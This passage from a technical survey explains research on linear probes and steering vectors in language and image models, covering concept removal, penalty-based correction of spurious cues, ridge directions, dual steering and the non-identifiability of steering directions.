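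A model can also encode a concept without using it for the behaviour in question. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* approximates parts of a language model with many individually removable features, then traces which features contribute to a probe's score and which to the next word or word fragment. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to a toxicity probe lowered its average score from 103 to 41 but never changed the next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time and left the probe's score at 102.

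The researchers sorted the features by what they influenced, which partly explains this separation. For comparison, removing the features that contributed to both the score and the next word lowered the score to about 37 and changed 38% of the next words. For truthfulness, removing the probe-only features changed 25% of the next words, so the two groups were less distinct. The test also covers only one word, and a toxicity signal might matter later in the text.

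### Training a network to ignore a concept

Researchers also use concept vectors to correct models that rely on the wrong cue, such as a timestamp that appears only on melanoma photographs. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned their image networks with an extra penalty for each image,

(g·w)²

This is the square of the concept sensitivity, so fine-tuning pushes the sensitivity towards zero. If w has an angle θ to the true direction v, and r is the stray direction, g·w is zero whenever

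g·v = −tan θ (g·r)

A network can therefore keep using the timestamp as long as its sensitivity along the stray direction cancels it.

To measure the result, they distributed each prediction over the pixels of the image and computed the share of this "relevance" that fell on the timestamp:

| Network | Before correction | Corrected with classifier weights | Corrected with the difference of means |
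|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.62 | 0.54–0.60 | 0.26 |
| ResNet18 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The large improvement occurred only in VGG16, including for real plasters in the photographs, where relevance fell from 0.51 to 0.31 with the difference of means and to 0.43–0.50 with classifier weights. The networks differed in correction depth as well as architecture. The researchers corrected VGG16 at the 11th of its 13 convolutional layers for the timestamps, and the other two networks after their last convolutional layer.

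Relevance measures only part of a correction's effect. When every test image carried a timestamp, ResNet18 was 54% accurate before correction, 54–60% after correction with classifier weights, and 73% with the difference of means. But the difference of means also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%, compared with 82–84% for classifier weights, so it evidently removed something useful as well. For the brightness concept in ResNet18, the difference of means did no better than the weakest classifier. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals were correlated with that direction.

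### Steering at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker added each of their ridge directions, which range from the classifier to the difference of means, to the activations of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B at six strengths. They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between next-word probabilities with and without the added direction on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They then compared the directions' steering effects at the same KL divergence.

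For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the gap in log-probability between the true answer to a question and the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones after the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was".

Detection worked best when the penalty λ was about equal to the average within-class variance, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance, which makes the direction much closer to the difference of means. The next table gives the steering effect when λ equals the variance, divided by the effect of the difference of means. In the matched version, the texts used to estimate the directions had the same format as the prompts used for steering.

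| Concept and texts | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, original | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Truthfulness, matched | 0.29 | 0.19 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, original | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment, matched | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

The 1.30 is mostly due to a weak comparison, because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of the difference of means in Gemma by two thirds.

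Each direction's cosine with the difference of means, together with how hard it could be pushed, explains most of the pattern. The classifier-like directions had cosines of only 0.25–0.46 and could be pushed 1.3–1.5 times as hard as the difference of means within the side-effect limit. If only the component along the difference of means changes the behaviour, a direction with a cosine of 0.3 and 1.4 times the push should have 0.42 times the effect of the difference of means. Across the family of directions, such predictions had a correlation of 0.91–1.00 with the measured effects. They were too low for Gemma, whose difference of means has a large component that contributes to neither detection nor steering.

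The researchers repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best range for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best range for detection was, and in 55 of these the two ranges didn't overlap. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of LLaMA, where the difference of means did not steer the model towards truth at all.

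With the original texts, an intermediate direction often steered better than the difference of means. It did so by at least 10%, with a 95% interval for the difference that excluded zero, in 29 of 30 combinations for sentiment and 9 of 30 for truthfulness. When Sadeghi and Becker checked one layer with matched texts, most of the advantage for sentiment disappeared. There is therefore strong evidence that a good detector is usually a poor choice for steering, but much weaker evidence about which direction is best.

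### Adding a probe vector in the dual space

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, give a theoretical reason not to add a probe vector to an activation. They consider the last layer of a language model, where the probability of each word y is proportional to exp(h·γ_y) and γ_y is a fixed vector for that word. A probe vector β, like a word vector, is something we multiply with h to get a score. It therefore belongs with the word vectors, in what mathematicians call the dual space. Each activation has a counterpart there, the average word vector under the model's predictions:

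φ(h) = Σ P(y | h) γ_y

Ordinary steering moves h to h + tβ, where t is the strength. Dual steering looks for a new activation whose counterpart is φ(h) + tβ.

To see why, suppose we want to raise the probe's score to some value c while changing the model's predictions as little as possible. If we measure change by the distance between activations, the answer is ordinary steering. If we measure it by the KL divergence from the old predictions to the new ones, we have to minimise

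log Σ exp(h·γ_y) − φ(h₀)·h

over all h with β·h = c, where h₀ is the original activation. The gradient of this expression is φ(h) − φ(h₀). At the minimum it must be perpendicular to the plane β·h = c, and so a multiple of β, which is dual steering.

A made-up example with three words shows the difference. Let the vectors for "father", "mother" and "friend" be (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The log-odds of "mother" against "father" are 2h₁, so the probe for gender is β = (2, 0). Steering from (−3, 0) to (3, 0) gives:

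| Activation | Father | Mother | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (−3, 0) | 95% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Halfway, ordinary steering, (0, 0) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Halfway, dual steering, (0, −2.3) | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| End, both methods, (3, 0) | 0.2% | 95% | 5% |

Ordinary steering makes "friend" much more likely along the way, although friendship is unrelated to the concept. Dual steering also lowers the second entry, which keeps the probability of "friend" fixed.

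In practice, dual steering takes many small steps along C⁻¹β, where C is the covariance of the word vectors under the current predictions. C⁻¹β transforms like a displacement when the coordinates of the activations change, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, unlike the result of adding β directly. When the model is almost certain of the next word, C is nearly singular, so dual steering adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to it.

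The experiments used Gemma-3-4B, with concepts such as English to French, and MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with captions. Dual steering and ordinary addition both produced the target concept, but dual steering disturbed the other probabilities less. The guarantee for unrelated words requires the probe to give the concept's exact probability for every activation, which a trained probe won't do. The theory also covers only the last layer, while most steering happens in the middle of a network. Ordinary addition often preserved the unrelated probabilities well when the vector was the difference of mean activations, which is already a displacement, so dual steering is most useful for someone who has only a probe.

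### Whether successful steering identifies the direction

Many vectors can steer a model towards the same behaviour. To a first approximation, adding v to an activation changes the output scores by Jv, where J is the matrix of the scores' derivatives with respect to that activation. Adding to v any vector that J maps to zero therefore leaves this change the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude from this that we can't identify a unique steering vector from behaviour alone. However, J differs between prompts, so a vector that has no effect on the scores for one prompt may affect them for another.

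They tested five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait, they computed the difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts and added a random perpendicular vector of length 1. Text classifiers rated the steered outputs. The perturbation changed the average rating by about 0.12–0.13 standard deviations, which is negligible by the usual convention. We would expect a small change even if J mapped no nonzero vector to zero, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular gradient. Adding a vector of length 1 also changes the direction of the difference of means less when that difference is longer.

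In a second test, they compared the difference of means with the direction of greatest variance in the same activations. The cosine between the two vectors was between −0.54 and 0.32, but the ratings they produced differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed partly in opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, but the ratings differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Similar ratings show that two vectors steer alike only if both clearly change the rating from its unsteered level. Otherwise, the ratings could be similar because neither vector has much effect.

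Sadeghi and Becker found clearer cases when they steered models towards answering "I don't know" to trivia questions. On questions where the models had been wrong and inconsistent, the difference of means raised the share of such answers by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18, so it steered about as well in Qwen and Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect still raised it by 7, 9 and 1, so a random control is necessary. When they used a linear map to translate Qwen's difference of means into Gemma's activation space, its cosine with Gemma's own was −0.36, yet it raised the share by 7 points.

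Even the strongest possible steering vector need not be the concept's displacement. Let g be the gradient of whatever score measures the steering effect. For a small step Δ, the side effect is about ½ΔᵀFΔ for some matrix F that depends on the neutral text. The step with the largest effect for a given side effect then points along

F⁻¹g

which depends on how the model computes its output and on what the researcher measures, but not on how the concept moves the activation.

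For instance, the class score z₁ + 3z₂ from the cat and happiness texts has gradient (1, 2). If F is the identity matrix, the best steering direction is also (1, 2), which raises the score more than twice as much per unit of length as the displacement for cats. But adding (1, 2) to a text with neither property gives a read-out of −1 for cats and 2 for happiness. A researcher who used this score to judge steering towards cats would see a success, even though, according to the read-outs, the vector had added happiness and removed cats.
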